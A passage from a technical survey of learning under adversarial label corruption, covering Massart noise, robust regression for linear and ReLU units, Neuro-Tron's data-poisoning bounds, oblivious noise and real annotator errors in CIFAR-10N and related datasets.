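3. Convert the resulting weights back to the original coordinates by multiplying them by A.

Near-isotropy guarantees that, in any direction, no example counts more than about 2d times the average. With m examples, the shares of true and false labels in the relevant regions differ from their expected values by about √(d/m), and the unequal weights can multiply this deviation by a factor of order d. The result has to stay below the gap 1 − 2η between true and false labels, which takes about d³/(1 − 2η)² examples.

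No suitable matrix exists if, for some k < d, more than a fraction k/d of the inputs lie in a subspace of dimension k. In that case, the algorithm finds such a subspace and solves the problem inside it first. It then subtracts the part of each remaining label that this solution explains and repeats the process in the remaining dimensions.

### Cutting away wrong weights for a ReLU unit

The absolute error of a ReLU unit isn't convex. For the single example x = 1, y = 1, the error is 1 at every negative weight, falls to 0 at w = 1 and then rises again. On the flat part, the gradient is zero, so it doesn't show which way to move the weight.

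Diakonikolas, Park and Tzamos use the ellipsoid method, which keeps a region known to contain w* and repeatedly cuts part of it away. At each step, a subroutine called a separation oracle takes the centre w₀ of the region and returns a hyperplane with w* on a known side. To find this hyperplane, it uses only inputs with w₀·x > 0. On these, a true label reveals the sign of (w₀ − w*)·x:

- If w₀·x is above the label, it is also above w*·x, because a ReLU label is never below w*·x.
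- If w₀·x is below the label, the label is positive and so equals w*·x.

The oracle adds x to a running total in the first case and subtracts it in the second, and g is the resulting average. Each true label contributes |(w₀ − w*)·x| to the product g·(w₀ − w*), while a false label subtracts at most that amount. If the true labels outweigh the false ones, the product is positive, so w* lies on the side of w₀ opposite to g. This is the directional condition again, restricted to inputs on which the current guess is active.

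For example, let w* = 1 and w₀ = 3, and suppose the adversary replaces 40% of the labels with a million. On positive inputs, the guess is too high for the 60% of labels that are true and too low for the rest, so going with the majority correctly places w* below 3. Unlike the Neuro-Tron update, this method uses only the signs of the errors, so a label of a million has no more influence than a label slightly above the guess.

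The active inputs change with every guess, so the algorithm must compute a new rescaling each time. It also needs enough active inputs for any guess, which is why the condition for ReLU units covers every half-space. The search stops when a guess fits at least half the labels exactly.

### Tests on synthetic and drug data

The synthetic test used 30 dimensions and 120 examples. Half of the inputs were close to the point (1, 0, …, 0), and the rest were spread over 30 clusters, one on each axis at a distance of 30. The second weight was 10 and the others were 1. The adversary could attack only the labels in the distant clusters, and it reversed their sign with probability η.

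This design is hard for ordinary absolute-error regression because each distant cluster contains only about two examples. For most weights, these two contribute about 60 to the sum of |r·x|, and the other 118 contribute only about 3 in total. If both labels in a cluster are false, the other examples contribute too little to outweigh them. Across 200 trials per setting, Diakonikolas, Park and Tzamos found that regression with radial isotropy gave exact recovery at higher noise rates and with fewer examples than regression on the original data or on inputs that were only shortened to length 1.

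The ReLU test used 240 examples from the same distribution with η = 0.4, and gradient descent instead of the ellipsoid method. Rescaling again improved the result. However, almost all of these inputs have positive w*·x, so the true unit behaves nearly like a linear function. One half-space contains only about one input in a hundred million, so the theorem would require an enormous sample. The test therefore supports the rescaling more than the guarantee for ReLU units.

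The real data came from drug discovery, with 410 features, 3,084 training examples and 1,000 test examples. The adversary multiplied each training label by −100 with probability η. The score was the share of test labels within 2 of the prediction. With very little noise, the rescaled method did slightly worse than ordinary absolute-error regression, but at moderate and high noise rates it did much better than both absolute-error regression and least squares. This attack ignores the inputs, so it is far from the worst attack allowed under the model.

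### When true labels are noisy too

Suppose an unattacked label is w*·x plus random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. No weight vector fits the unattacked labels exactly, so an adversary can hide small changes within the noise. If every input is x = 1, the task is to find the centre of a bell curve. At η = 0.1, an adversary can make bell curves with centres 0.28σ apart produce identical data, so any estimate is off by at least 0.14σ in one of the two cases. Chen and colleagues note that, in general, no algorithm can guarantee a root-mean-square clean error below a constant times ησ.

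Given enough data, their own algorithm comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit:

root-mean-square clean error ≲ ησ·√ln(1/η)

At η = 0.1, the extra factor is about 1.5. The guarantee covers any inputs of bounded length, even ones that an adversary picks one at a time in response to earlier predictions. The bound doesn't depend on R, the size of the true weight vector. This matters when R is much larger than σ, as with a robot arm whose actions need very different amounts of force but have predictable results.

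For η below one third, the algorithm gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, then alternates between fitting w by weighted least squares and choosing new weights that minimize the weighted squared error. Without limits, the second step could discard every example that fits poorly, so the algorithm caps the total discarded weight at about ηn. For every direction v, it also caps the discarded part's share of the total of (v·x)² at about η.

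The limit on each direction relies on the coins. Because they ignore the inputs, the examples open to attack make up about a share η of the total in every direction, so discarding exactly those is allowed. Suppose a tenth of the inputs are 1 and the rest are 0. With η = 0.1, the algorithm may discard only about a tenth of the examples at x = 1, however badly they fit. (An adversary who could choose locations would falsify all of them, which is why no such guarantee exists for worst-case label noise.)

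At η = 1/3, the alternation can get stuck. Suppose a third of the labels follow a false line and the rest follow the true one. If each false label has full weight and each true label has half weight, the two groups balance, and the best fit is the line midway between them. Both groups are equally far from that line, so changing the weights doesn't reduce the error. For η between 1/3 and 1/2, Chen and colleagues replace the alternation with a sum-of-squares program, a larger convex problem that is solved in place of the original and can't get stuck in this way. For noise of size at most σ, its error bound is proportional to σ·2η/(1 − 2η), an expression that equals 4σ at η = 0.4 and 49σ at η = 0.49.

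Diakonikolas, Park and Tzamos point out that when σ = 0, the error bound in these results falls only as the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The results therefore don't give exact recovery from a fixed number of examples. The bound also grows in proportion to R.

### Why convex losses fall short

Minimising absolute errors works with exact labels because the error on a true label rises as soon as w moves away from w*. But when noise scatters the true labels around the line, a small change in w brings the line closer to some of them and farther from others, so the average error barely changes at first. A minority of false labels can then shift the estimate slightly, and a slight shift causes large prediction errors at distant inputs.

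Chen and colleagues prove this with an example in which w* = 0, so the true labels are pure noise with σ = 1. Nearly all inputs are 1, and a fraction η/(10R) are −R. With η = 0.1 and R = 10,000, one input in a million is −10,000. At x = 1, the adversary replaces a tenth of the labels with 10,001. Minimising the absolute error then gives w ≈ 0.126, even with unlimited data.

At x = 1 this is a small mistake, but at x = −10,000 the prediction is about −1,260 when the true labels are close to 0. The rare inputs add about 1.6 to the average squared clean error, which is roughly 70 times η²σ²·ln(1/η), the square of the bound above without its constant. The data are sufficient to avoid this, since the labels at −10,000 determine w* very precisely. The method gives those inputs too little weight because its loss grows only linearly for large errors. Squared error would give them more weight, but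 would also give false labels unlimited influence.

By the theorem, for every convex loss, including the Huber loss (squared for small errors and absolute for large ones), there is a distribution on which the squared clean error is at least of order η³Rσ. The error therefore grows without limit as R does. Radial isotropy doesn't contradict this, because it reweights the examples before the method minimises anything, and its guarantee is for exact labels.

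### Normally distributed inputs

The failure of convex losses depends on rare, distant inputs. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, minimising the Huber loss achieves an error of order ησ. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) gives an algorithm that achieves the same error in almost linear time, even when the adversary also replaces inputs.

If the inputs stay clean, a learner with unlimited computing time can do better, because small errors in the slope are easier to detect at large inputs. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* uses this in a method for inputs that are single numbers. The method discards all examples with |x| below a cut-off t and minimises the absolute error on the rest. With a million examples and η = 0.1, the paper's cut-off is about 2.1, which keeps only 3% of the data.

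In d dimensions, the best possible error with n examples is, up to a constant factor:

σ·(√(d/n) + η/√ln(nη²/d + e))

where e ≈ 2.718. The second term goes to zero as n grows, but very slowly. At η = 0.1, a million examples per dimension reduce it to about a third of ησ, and a trillion reduce it only to about a fifth.

Reaching this error in many dimensions seems to take too long. An input can be long without extending far in the direction where the current estimate is wrong, so the paper's method searches all directions. The paper also proves that any statistical query algorithm with an error of smaller order than ησ needs exponentially many queries or exponentially precise ones. Clean inputs therefore don't improve the order of the error for efficient algorithms of this type.

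### The barrier at one half, and noise that ignores the input

When η = 1/2, half of the labels can follow w₁·x and the other half w₂·x, so no algorithm can determine which vector is the true one. Chen and colleagues add that even finding both candidates is computationally hard in general, with or without ordinary noise.

Under oblivious noise, each label is w*·x + z, where z is drawn independently of x from a fixed distribution and equals 0 with probability α. The adversary can't imitate a second line, because that requires shifting each label by (w₂ − w₁)·x, which depends on x. In terms of the attack oracle, β is constant and the adversary must draw every shift from the same distribution.

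Learning is then possible even if most labels are false. Suppose 60% of labels are too high by exactly 5. The points lie on two parallel lines, both with slope w*. If the learner saw labels for only one input, it would fail under the same corruption, because most labels would have the same wrong value.

A Massart adversary can imitate an oblivious one if its rate is slightly higher. By Diakonikolas, Park and Tzamos's bound, a rate of 0.344 is enough to imitate oblivious corruption of exactly 30% of 1,000 labels with probability at least 98%. Their algorithms therefore also work under oblivious noise at rates below one half, but higher rates require specialised methods.

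With normally distributed inputs and no ordinary noise, a sample on the order of d/α examples contains enough true labels to determine w*, because slightly more than d points on one hyperplane through the origin identify it. Finding those points by trial and error would take far too long. According to *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the best efficient algorithms need on the order of d/α² examples. For d = 100 and α = 0.01, that is a million instead of 10,000.

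The paper proves that efficient statistical query algorithms need at least about √d/α² examples, or 100,000 in this case. In its hard example, the shifts are whole multiples of a small number and follow a bell curve. A share α of the shifts are zero, so those labels are correct, but estimated averages are almost the same as under continuous bell-curve noise, where no label is exactly right. The paper conjectures that the true requirement is d/α², which would make the existing algorithms about as good as possible.

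A special case called planted linear regression is easier. Under oblivious noise, minimising absolute errors works if the number of true labels among n examples in d dimensions is well above √(nd), which is 10,000 for a million examples in 100 dimensions. For the planted problem, *Algorithms for adaptive and heteroskedastic linear regression at the computational threshold* (2026) gives a polynomial-time method that needs only about d^(3/4)·n^(1/4) true labels, or 1,000 in the same example. It also proves that convex losses can't recover w* in the planted problem with far fewer than 10,000, so their weakness isn't confined to unusual inputs.

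### Reporting a range instead of one answer

When an adversary chooses which labels to replace, a learner may be unable to recover the target but can still report which predictions remain possible. Blum and Nguyen (2026), in *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression*, do this for functions whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. The adversary may corrupt up to b examples. For a new input, the learner returns the values given by every such function that fits all but b of the labels.

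For example, let L = 1 and b = 1, and suppose three inputs have the labels 10, −10 and 0. The new input is at distance 1 from the first two and 10 from the third. The first two inputs are at most 2 apart, so no permitted function fits both 10 and −10, and one of these labels must be false. The prediction is therefore between 9 and 10 or between −10 and −9. The median of the three labels, 0, is impossible at the new input.

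Their algorithm finds the exact range in time of order n² + b⁴. Under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logical satisfiability problems, no algorithm can reduce the dependence on n much below n². The range doesn't depend on how the adversary chose its b examples, but it is small only if enough nearby inputs have consistent labels.

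## Numerical labels shifted by a bounded amount

If an adversary can change a label to any number, a learner has to limit each label's influence. Under the original attack oracle, no shift exceeds θ, so a simple method that averages raw errors can get close to w*. The adversary can keep it from reaching w* exactly, but the method tolerates β(x) above one half at some inputs. The published guarantees for this method are much weaker than its actual performance, mainly because the proofs use the full length of the input to measure each attack.

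### The Neuro-Tron update

Karmakar and colleagues study two-layer networks in which all k hidden units share one weight vector w, called a filter. Unit i multiplies the input by a fixed matrix Aᵢ before applying the filter, and the network averages the results:

f_w(x) = average over i of σ(w·Aᵢx)

Here σ(z) equals z when z is positive and αz when it is negative, so α = 0 gives ordinary ReLU units. In a convolutional network, each Aᵢ selects one patch of an image, and the network applies the same filter to every patch. With one unit and no matrix, the network is a single ReLU unit.

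For each batch, Neuro-Tron makes the following update:

new w = w + s · M · average of (y − f_w(x))·x

M is a fixed matrix that converts a vector of the input's length into one of the filter's length. Gradient descent would need a matrix that changes with w and x, because different units are active at different inputs. For a single ReLU unit, M can be the identity. Neuro-Tron then differs from gradient descent only in using the inputs with w·x < 0, which gradient descent skips.

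This simplification works because the theorem assumes symmetric inputs, meaning that x and −x are equally likely. A ReLU unit outputs |w·x| at whichever has a positive dot product with w, and zero at the other. The output times the input therefore averages to half of (w·x)x over the pair. On average, the update moves w as it would in linear regression, but at half the speed.

### From one update to a trade-off

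Let r be the distance ‖w − w*‖ before an update. The proof bounds the average squared distance after it:

average new r² ≤ r² − s(1 + α)λ₁·r² + 2sθλ₂·E[β(x)‖x‖]·r + terms in s²

The second term comes from the true labels and contracts w towards w*. Its strength depends on λ₁, the smallest eigenvalue of ĀΣMᵀ, where Ā is the average of the matrices Aᵢ and Σ is the average of xxᵀ. The theorem requires λ₁ to be positive so that the contraction acts in every direction.

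The third term comes from the adversary's shifts. A shift of ξ at input x adds 2sξ·(w − w*)·Mx to the squared distance, before averaging over the batch. The proof replaces ξ by its largest size θ, the coin flip by its probability β(x), and (w − w*)·Mx by r·λ₂‖x‖, where λ₂ is the largest factor by which M stretches a vector. None of these steps depends on how the adversary chooses ξ, so the bound holds even when the shifts depend on all earlier data.

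The contraction is proportional to r² and the push only to r. Far from w* the contraction is stronger, and close to w* the push is. To find where they balance, Karmakar and colleagues use the inequality 2θr ≤ θ² + r², which splits the push into a constant and a multiple of r². For small steps, the average of r² then falls to about θ²/c, where

c = (1 + α)λ₁ / (λ₂·E[β(x)‖x‖]) − 1

Markov's inequality says that a nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. Applying it to r² gives the trade-off between accuracy and failure probability:

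ε²δ = θ²/c

The guarantee requires that c > 0, that the shift bound be strictly below the θ in this formula, and that the number of updates grow with the logarithm of the initial distance. Cutting the failure probability to a quarter of its value doubles the error bound.

With a single input coordinate, the bound is close to the actual error. In the earlier example, x is uniform between −2 and 2, w* = 1, θ = 0.5 and β(x) = |x|/4. Here λ₁ = 4/3, λ₂ = 1 and E[β(x)|x|] = 1/3, so c = 3 and the root-mean-square error in w is at most 0.5/√3, or about 0.29. An adversary who adds 0.5 to the label at positive inputs and subtracts 0.5 at negative ones, whenever the coin flip allows it, moves the weight to 1.25, an error of 0.25.

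### A ReLU unit in 100 dimensions

The bound becomes much looser in high dimensions. For a single ReLU unit with standard Gaussian inputs, λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1. In n = 100 dimensions, the average of ‖x‖ is 9.975. If β is constant,

c = 1/(9.975·β) − 1

This is positive only for β below about 0.1. At β = 0.05, the theorem places w within 3.2θ of w* with 90% probability. The largest permitted β falls as 1/√n, so it is about 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions.

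Convolution lowers the limit on β further. Suppose the 100 coordinates form ten separate patches of ten, and M equals Ā. Then λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.316, and the theorem requires β below about 0.032.

Karmakar and colleagues also ask when the learned network's risk, its average squared clean error, is below θ². They bound the risk by ε² times the average of ‖x‖², which is 100 here. With δ = 0.1, c must therefore exceed 1,000, so β must be below about 0.0001, or one label in 10,000.

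Even then, a target error of θ² is easy to meet. The labels the learner receives have an average squared error of at most βθ², because most of them are true. At β = 0.0001, that is at most one ten-thousandth of the target.

Karmakar, Mukherjee and Papamarkou (2023), in *Depth-2 neural networks under a data-poisoning attack*, propose increasing the network's outer-layer weights as a defence. If these weights quadruple while θ stays fixed, the first term in c also quadruples. In the one-dimensional example, c rises from 3 to 15 and the error bound falls from 0.29 to 0.13.

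The gain comes from making the true labels four times as large while the adversary's shifts stay the same size. This requires control over the network that generates the labels, and an adversary whose limit doesn't grow with the labels. A learner who multiplies the received labels by four gains nothing, because this also multiplies the shifts by four.

### Measuring the push in one direction

The calculation in this subsection is not part of the published proofs. It shows that the dependence on √n comes from the proof and not from the algorithm, at least when the steps are small.

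For a single ReLU unit, the push depends on E[β(x)|u·x|], where u is the unit vector pointing from w* to w. The published proof instead uses E[β(x)‖x‖], which is larger. For standard Gaussian inputs in n dimensions, the average of |u·x| is √(2/π), about 0.80, whatever n is, while the average of ‖x‖ is about √n.

It also helps to balance the contraction and the push directly. Let R be the root-mean-square distance from w*. The average distance is at most R, so for constant β and small s, one update changes the average squared distance by at most

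−s·R² + 2s·θ·β·0.80·R

This is negative whenever R is above 1.6θβ, so R settles at or below that value. An adversary can force an error of exactly 1.6θβ by fixing a direction u and always choosing a shift of θ with the sign of u·x, so no smaller bound for Neuro-Tron is possible in this limit.

The table gives the resulting bounds on R in 100 dimensions, as multiples of θ.

| Calculation | β = 0.001 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.2 |
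|---|---|---|---|
| Published trade-off | 0.10 | 1.00 | No guarantee |
| Direct balance, using ‖x‖ | 0.020 | 1.00 | 3.99 |
| Direct balance, using the size of u·x | 0.0016 | 0.080 | 0.32 |

The middle row shows that the condition c > 0 is also an artifact of the proof. The inequality 2θr ≤ θ² + r² treats θ and r equally, although one measures labels and the other measures weights. Balancing the terms directly removes the condition, but the factor √n remains until |u·x| replaces ‖x‖.

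The bound on the risk improves for the same reason. The squared difference between two ReLU units is at most ((w − w*)·x)², which averages r² for these inputs instead of 100r². With δ = 0.1, Neuro-Tron's risk is below θ² for β up to about 0.2, whereas the limit on β in the published analysis is 0.0001. By the same calculation, the learned unit is on average more accurate than its training labels if β is below about 0.39.

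These numbers leave out the terms in s², which still grow with the dimension when batches are small. The published bounds on those terms are also loose. With true labels and very large batches, the published bound gives a best step size of 1/20,000, and halving the average squared distance takes about 28,000 updates. If the proof instead bounds the average update in its own direction, a step size of 1/2 is safe and three updates are enough for the same reduction.

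### Why the companion algorithm needs labels above θ

Karmakar and Mukherjee drop the symmetry assumption. Their algorithm fits a linear function to the labels above θ, which can only come from inputs where the true unit is active.

A lower cut-off would let in harmful examples. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the cut-off is 0.4 instead of 0.5. At x = −2, an adversary can raise the label from its true value of 0 to 0.5. The linear function with w = 1 predicts −2 there, so the example contributes (0.5 + 2)·(−2) = −5 to the update. An attack at x = 2 can contribute at most 0.5·2 = 1.

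The cut-off also discards good examples. An attack can lower a true label of up to 2θ to θ or less, so only inputs with w*·x > 2θ are certain to remain. In this theorem, λ₁ is therefore the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ, where inputs with w*·x ≤ 2θ contribute zero. Similarly, β₁ is the average of β(x)‖x‖, where inputs with w*·x ≤ 0 contribute zero. If no true label exceeds 2θ, λ₁ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

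The proof again bounds a push proportional to r, but it includes an adjustable constant K:

2θβ₁r ≤ Kθ²β₁² + r²/K

This leads to the published trade-off, which holds for any K above 1/(2λ₁):

ε²δ = β₁²Kθ² / (2λ₁ − 1/K)

The theorem leaves K open, but the best choice is easy to find. The part that depends on K equals K²/(2λ₁K − 1). Setting its derivative to zero gives K = 1/λ₁, where this part equals 1/λ₁². The trade-off becomes:

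ε√δ = θβ₁/λ₁

This is the distance at which the contraction 2sλ₁r² equals the push 2sθβ₁r. β has no separate limit, so the guarantee remains finite even if the adversary can shift every label.

In the one-dimensional example, β₁ = 1/6 and λ₁ = 7/12, so the root-mean-square error is at most 0.143. An adversary who always adds 0.5 produces an error of 0.127, so this bound is also nearly exact in one dimension. The error is about half of Neuro-Tron's because attacks on negative inputs no longer have an effect. Halving θ to 0.25 more than halves the bound, to 0.063, because more inputs are then certain to pass the cut-off.

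Like the bound for Neuro-Tron, this bound is weak in high dimensions. With standard Gaussian inputs and a w* long enough that almost all positive labels exceed 2θ, the bound is θβ times the average of ‖x‖, which grows with the dimension. For small steps, replacing ‖x‖ with |u·x| reduces the bound to 0.80θβ in any dimension.

### What the simulations test

Karmakar and Mukherjee tested their algorithm on standard Gaussian inputs in 500 dimensions, with θ = 2, batches of 16 and several constant values of β. The distance from w* fell and then levelled off, at a higher value for larger β. With β fixed at 0.5, a larger θ raised the final error, and the algorithm reached low errors sooner with larger batches. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which keeps examples with w·x > 0 instead of those with labels above θ, performed almost identically but has no matching guarantee.

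The attack alternated between adding and subtracting θ, so the shifts largely cancelled out. They didn't cancel completely because a true label between 0 and 2θ passes the cut-off if the attack raises it but not if the attack lowers it. The imbalance is small when most positive labels are well above 2θ.

A rough calculation for β = 0.5 and a long w* shows how much the cancellation matters. With the simulations' step size of 0.01, random variation between batches leaves a typical error of about 0.6 under alternating shifts. Reducing the step size to 0.001 lowers this error to about 0.2. An adversary who always adds 2 moves the weights by about 0.8 on average, and smaller steps don't reduce this. The learner can therefore average away the kind of error shown in the simulations, but not the kind that the theorem concerns.

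The theorem's bound for these settings is about 22, or 28 times the error that the steady attack causes. The simulations also used a step size of 0.01, while the theorem requires one below about 0.000015 even with true labels, roughly 660 times smaller. The simulations therefore show that the algorithm works far outside the proved range, but they don't test the proved trade-off.

In their 2023 experiments, Karmakar and colleagues used networks with ten hidden units and a filter of 25 weights. They drew inputs from two normal distributions, a Laplace distribution and a Student's t distribution. In one set of runs, θ was 0.25 and β ranged from 0.005 to 0.9. In the other, β was 0.5 and θ ranged from 0 to 4.

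Without attacks, Neuro-Tron recovered the filter to within about 10⁻¹⁴. With attacks, its error rose with both β and θ, but it was more accurate and converged faster than stochastic gradient descent. This was true even for the t distribution, which the theorem does not cover because its fourth moment is infinite. The paper did not check the theorem's other assumptions in these runs.

These runs used the same alternating shifts. Neuro-Tron has no cut-off, so with batches of 16 the shifts cancel completely on average. The comparison with gradient descent therefore tests the methods under noise that averages to zero, and gives little evidence about which one better withstands an adversary who steadily shifts labels in one direction.

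### When the adversary may shift every label

Both 2020 papers describe their guarantees as nearly optimal in the worst case. Their argument covers only the case where β(x) = 1 at every input, so the adversary can use the trick from the first section to imitate a unit with different weights. If no input is longer than R, the adversary can force an error of θ/R on any algorithm that recovers the weights from clean data.

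Some error is therefore unavoidable, but the theorem's error bound can be far larger. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius R in 100 dimensions. At β = 1, Neuro-Tron's constant c is R/100 − 1, so the theorem applies only if R is above 100. The gap between the bound and the unavoidable error is smallest at R = 200, where c = 1. With δ = 0.1, the bound is then θ/√0.1 = 3.2θ, which is 632 times the error of θ/200 that imitation forces.

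Karmakar and colleagues call the guarantee optimal up to a constant, but that constant depends on the inputs. In this family of examples, the ratio is at least 2n/√δ, so it grows with the dimension.

A slower learner could come much closer to the limit. With unlimited data, it could return any weight vector whose predictions are within θ of all the labels. The true vector always meets this condition. Any two vectors that meet it differ by at most 2θ in their predictions at every input, so on this sphere they are at most 4θ/R apart. The learner's error is therefore at most four times the error that imitation forces. Finding such a vector may take far too long, but the factor of 632 is not inherent to the problem.

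The imitation argument also needs bounded inputs. With Gaussian inputs, imitating any other weight vector would sometimes require a shift larger than θ, and a learner with enough data would eventually see an input where that happens.

For accurate predictions instead of accurate weights, Karmakar and Mukherjee prove a result that makes no assumption about the distribution of the inputs. It concerns GLM-Tron, an older algorithm that applies the Neuro-Tron update to a whole fixed data set at once with a step size of 1. If no input is longer than 1 and every label may be off by up to θ, the average squared clean error of a ReLU unit on that data set falls below

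ε + θ² + 4θ‖w*‖

By the argument in the proof, this takes at most ‖w*‖²/ε updates. The bound doesn't depend on the dimension, but it is weak when ‖w*‖ is large. With ‖w*‖ = 10 and θ = 0.1, the root-mean-square error can be as large as 2. The ReLU unit that best fits the labels has an error of at most 2θ = 0.2, because both it and the true unit fit the labels to within θ on average. Finding that best fit is computationally hard in general.

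GLM-Tron's guarantee improves when fewer labels are shifted. The proof uses θ only to bound the average of ξ·x over the data set. If a fraction p of the labels are shifted, that average is at most pθ, so pθ can replace θ in the bound. With p = 0.1 in the example, the largest possible error falls from 2 to about 0.63.

### When the adversary chooses which labels to shift

The bounded-shift oracle also has a worst-case counterpart, in which the adversary chooses which labels to shift. *Deep lifts* (2026) studies neural networks in such a setting. The adversary sees all the inputs before shifting up to m labels, each by a limited amount. Because m limits only the total number of shifted labels, the adversary can put all m shifts in one region.

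For a single neuron, a general result about adversarial label noise gives a bound in terms of θ. Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2023), in *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness*, give an efficient algorithm whose observed squared error is within a constant factor C of the best possible, for ReLU units and suitably spread inputs. Under an attack oracle whose adversary fixes its strategy in advance, w* has an observed squared error of at most θ² times the average attack probability. The root-mean-square clean error of the algorithm's answer is at most the sum of the two root-mean-square observed errors, which gives:

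root-mean-square clean error ≤ (√C + 1)·θ·√(average attack probability)

plus a small error from limited data. This holds wherever the adversary concentrates its attacks, and the factor √n does not appear. The bound shrinks only with the square root of the average, however. Neuro-Tron's actual error against a constant β is proportional to β itself, so for rare attacks spread evenly over Gaussian inputs, the simpler algorithm can be more accurate.

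### When fewer than half the labels are open to attack

Diakonikolas and colleagues describe the bounded-shift oracle as similar to Massart noise but more restrictive, and *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* also groups it with stricter forms of Massart noise. Both descriptions hold if β(x) is capped below one half. The original definition has no such cap, so it allows an adversary with β(x) = 1 on some inputs, which is outside the Massart model however small its shifts are.

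Under the cap, a bounded shift is one of the false values that an adversary could write under Massart noise. The exact-recovery algorithm for ReLU units from the previous section therefore works without change, and doesn't need to know θ. For standard Gaussian inputs in 100 dimensions and β = 0.05, its formula gives a sample size of about five million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With that many examples, the algorithm returns w* exactly with probability at least 90%, while Neuro-Tron's theorem guarantees only an error of at most 3.2θ with the same probability. The relation between ε, δ and θ thus comes from these simple updates and their proofs, and other learners can avoid it.

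If β(x) = 0.6 everywhere, false labels can outnumber true ones and the exact-recovery guarantee no longer applies. But because each shift is bounded, Neuro-Tron with small steps still has a root-mean-square error of at most about 0.96θ in any dimension, by the calculation with |u·x|. It therefore remains accurate when the adversary can change most labels but only slightly.

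## Which model fits real label corruption

Whether β(x) stays below one half depends on how people collect the labels, especially on who assigns items to annotators and how hard the items are. The labels alone provide little evidence for such a cap, so most of the evidence has to come from the collection process.

### Who decides which annotator gets which item

Suppose a platform assigns each item to one annotator at random, and hostile annotators supply a share η of all labels. Every item then has the same probability η of going to a hostile annotator. Honest annotators also make mistakes. If they get item x wrong with probability ρ(x), the probability that its label is open to corruption or error is:

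β(x) = η + (1 − η)·ρ(x)

When the hostile share η is 0.1, the corruption probability reaches one half at an honest error rate ρ(x) of about 0.44. Capping this probability below one half therefore requires limits on both the hostile share and the honest error rate for the hardest items.

Assignment records can support the first limit if they show that annotators couldn't decline or swap items. The hostile share must also be measured as a share of labels, not accounts. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected labels for 50,000 small photographs by randomly assigning each task of ten images to three paid workers. They paid a bonus to workers who completed more tasks than average. Under such a scheme, a few very active accounts could supply a large share of the labels.

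Assigning items to annotators at random doesn't make attacks on different labels independent. Suppose ten annotators share the work equally and each is hostile with probability 0.1. The attack probability β(x) is 0.1 for every item, but in about one project in 600, at least five of the ten annotators are hostile and control at least half of the labels. Giving each annotator more items doesn't reduce this risk.

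If annotators choose their own items, the attack probability β(x) can reach one. Hostile annotators who supply 10% of the labels can pick a tenth of the items and label all of them, so β(x) = 1 on those items. They can do much the same under random assignment if they are allowed to return tasks until they get one they want.

If hostile annotators supply 10% of the labels and honest annotators make no errors, collecting three labels per item and taking the majority cuts the share of items the hostile annotators control from 10% to 2.8%, provided items are assigned at random. If hostile annotators can choose their items, the share rises to 15%, because they need only two labels to control each item.

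A spam filter that learns from users' reports is an example of the second case, since users decide which messages to report. The best available evidence is a limit on the total number of corrupted labels, such as the number of accounts an attacker could run times the number of reports each may file. That supports using the worst-case label noise model. If the attacker can also send the messages, the inputs aren't clean either, and only the models that allow changed inputs apply.

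### What human errors look like

In CIFAR-10N, a dataset from Wei and colleagues, each label had a 17–18% chance of being wrong. At least one of the three labels was wrong for 40.2% of images, and taking the majority of the three reduced the error rate to 9.0%.

These figures show that some images are harder than others. If every image had the same error rate and workers erred independently, about 44% of images would have at least one wrong label. The errors instead cluster on fewer images. If workers do err independently, the error rate must vary across images with a standard deviation of more than 0.1. We can't tell from the totals whether it exceeds one half for any image.

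Part of this variation is between classes; for example, people often confuse trucks with cars. To look for variation within classes, Wei and colleagues divided each class into five groups of similar images. They compared the wrong labels in each group with simulated noise that depended only on the class. A statistical test rejected the class-only explanation, with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶.

The second data set, CIFAR-100N, has 100 classes. One worker labeled each image, and 40.2% of the labels are wrong. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label is wrong. More than half of the labels in those classes are therefore wrong, so the error rate must exceed one half for some images. Not all of the errors come from confusing one class with another. When a photograph officially labeled "flatfish" showed a man holding the fish, workers tended to answer "man".

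Human errors also hurt learning more than simulated ones at the same rate. Wei and colleagues built a "worst" label set by using a wrong label whenever any of the three workers chose one. This is like giving an adversary three chances per image, so a single-label error rate of 21% is enough to push β(x) above one half. A standard network trained on these labels reached 77.7% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 86.7% under simulated noise with the same rates of confusion between classes. With majority-vote labels, the figures were 87.8% and 92.1%. The gap was below half a percentage point for DivideMix, a method that treats examples with suspicious labels as unlabelled.

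Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, ran a similar comparison on 89,996 training images of bowel tissue in nine classes. With half of the labels open to flipping, a standard network's best accuracy was 93.8% under random flips and 76.6% under input-dependent noise. But the simulation of input-dependent noise drew each image's flip rate at random, so the image influenced only which wrong label replaced the true one. Random flips spread the false labels over eight classes, about 6% each, while the input-dependent noise favoured classes that a trained network found similar. The drop in accuracy therefore comes mainly from which wrong labels were assigned, not from which images were mislabelled. By the end of training, the networks had fitted false labels in both cases, and accuracy was lower under random flips (52.3%) than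 under input-dependent noise (56.5%).

Some items are hard for everyone to label because the input is poor. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, simulated this by degrading images and table entries, then having a varied pool of classifiers label them. For example, a handwritten 5 looks like an 8 once specks fill its gaps. Across 90 settings, the popular methods DivideMix and Co-Teaching failed on some of this noise, although both handled a similar amount of noise from unreliable annotators. If the input misleads every annotator in the same way, hiring more of them doesn't lower β(x).

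### Why noisy labels alone don't reveal β(x)

Let T(x) be the table of probabilities that each true label of x becomes each observed label. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) expresses the distribution of observed labels at x as T(x) times the distribution of true labels. The observed labels give information only about this product, which doesn't determine the two factors.

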